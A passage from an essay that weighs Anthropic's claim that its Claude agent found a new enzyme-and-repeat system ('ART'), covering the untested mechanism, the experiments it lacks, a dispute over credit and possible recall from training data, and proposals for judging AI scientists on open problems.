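These results rule out silent DNA as an explanation for the array, but they leave several alternatives to the proposed mechanism. The enzyme could be a relic that no longer works. It could be active but copy some other RNA, while the array's RNAs interfere with the bacterium on their own. The neighbouring genes could have unrelated functions. Among 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, a few are likely to lie beside something striking by coincidence. Coincidence is a less likely explanation if the same three parts occur together in distantly related phages, because unrelated neighbours tend to separate as genomes rearrange.

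Anthropic also argues from analogy. Only a handful of known systems combine these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This makes the posit more plausible, but the sample is small and probably biased, because biologists have studied such systems most closely when they turned out to be useful tools. The posit gets firmer support from what biologists already know about retrons, in which a bacterial reverse transcriptase copies an RNA encoded beside it. Because it fits this background knowledge, the posit is hardly ad hoc on Schindler's definition, but it is still untested.

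### The missing experiments

The history of CRISPR includes the sort of test that ART lacks. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues noticed the repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups found that the sequences between repeats matched viruses, and suggested that the array protects bacteria from infection. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues added sequences matching a phage to the array, and the bacteria became resistant to that phage. The resistance disappeared when they removed the sequences. The match between sequences could have had other explanations, but it would be hard to explain why editing the array switches resistance on and off unless the array is involved.

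Biochemists could run similar experiments on ART. They could purify the enzyme, give it the short RNAs, and see whether it copies them into DNA. They could disable the enzyme's active site and check whether infection changes. They could also replace one repeat in the RNA. If the RNAs direct the enzyme, this should change what the enzyme acts on without changing most of its other behaviour. This last experiment would come closest to Hacking's standard, because the experimenters would be using the RNA to control something else.

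No laboratory outside Anthropic has reported an experiment on ART. Anthropic still describes ART's function as unknown on a page last modified on 28 October.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, reviewed the preprint, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it "merits further investigation". Other biologists were more critical. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which one argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

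### What the dispute over credit changes

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that colleagues there had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this, but they had shared research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worries that Anthropic used that research to train later models. Anthropic answers that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. It also says it knows of no earlier publication describing ART. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many people in the field know about these systems.

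The dispute matters for how much this one success shows about the reliability of Claude's searches. An agent that had learned about the repeats in training would be like the person in Maher's example who recites coin-toss results that are already known. The dispute doesn't affect whether the repeats exist. If anything, because a second group noticed them independently, they are less likely to be an artefact of how Anthropic processed the sequences.

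Yoon and colleagues have some evidence against recall as the explanation. The session transcripts show the agent examining the DNA before it remarked on the repeats, and the team traces its behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA in general. The agent could therefore have noticed the repeats without recall, though something in training may still have made this enzyme seem worth examining.

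Part of the argument is about the word "discovery". In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman distinguish discoveries that reveal a gap in knowledge from those that bridge one. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a student, noticed a recurring signal in radio telescope records that she could not explain. It came from the first known pulsar, and people credit her with the discovery even though others helped explain its significance. Claude's observation could also count as a discovery that reveals a gap. Establishing the mechanism would bridge that gap, but this requires evidence that a DNA sequence can't provide.

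### Judging AI scientists on open problems

Anthropic's descriptions differ on how much Claude did. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny quotes the preprint as saying that, after the search, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the find was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's.

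In August 2026, a month before the announcement, King had proposed judging AI scientists on unresolved problems, with a record of everything the machine contributed. Systems would find it much harder to succeed on such problems by recalling the answer, although unpublished work like Mestre's shows that it can be difficult to establish whether a problem is unresolved. A full record would show which ideas came from people and how many hypotheses the system tried before the one someone chose to publish.

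ART would suit such a trial. Before anyone runs the experiments, the agents could record what they expect the enzyme to copy, what they expect its partner to do, and which results would count against those predictions. Anthropic could also publish what became of the other 18 reports from the search, since one promising find is little evidence of how often Claude's searches succeed. King and colleagues published results for all 20 of Adam's hypotheses, so readers could work out how often the robot was right.

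A complete answer could take a long time. Biologists identified the reverse transcriptase in retrons in 1989 but did not show until 2020 that retrons defend bacteria against phages. Testing smaller predictions would give results sooner. A laboratory could probably determine in months whether the purified enzyme copies the array's RNA.
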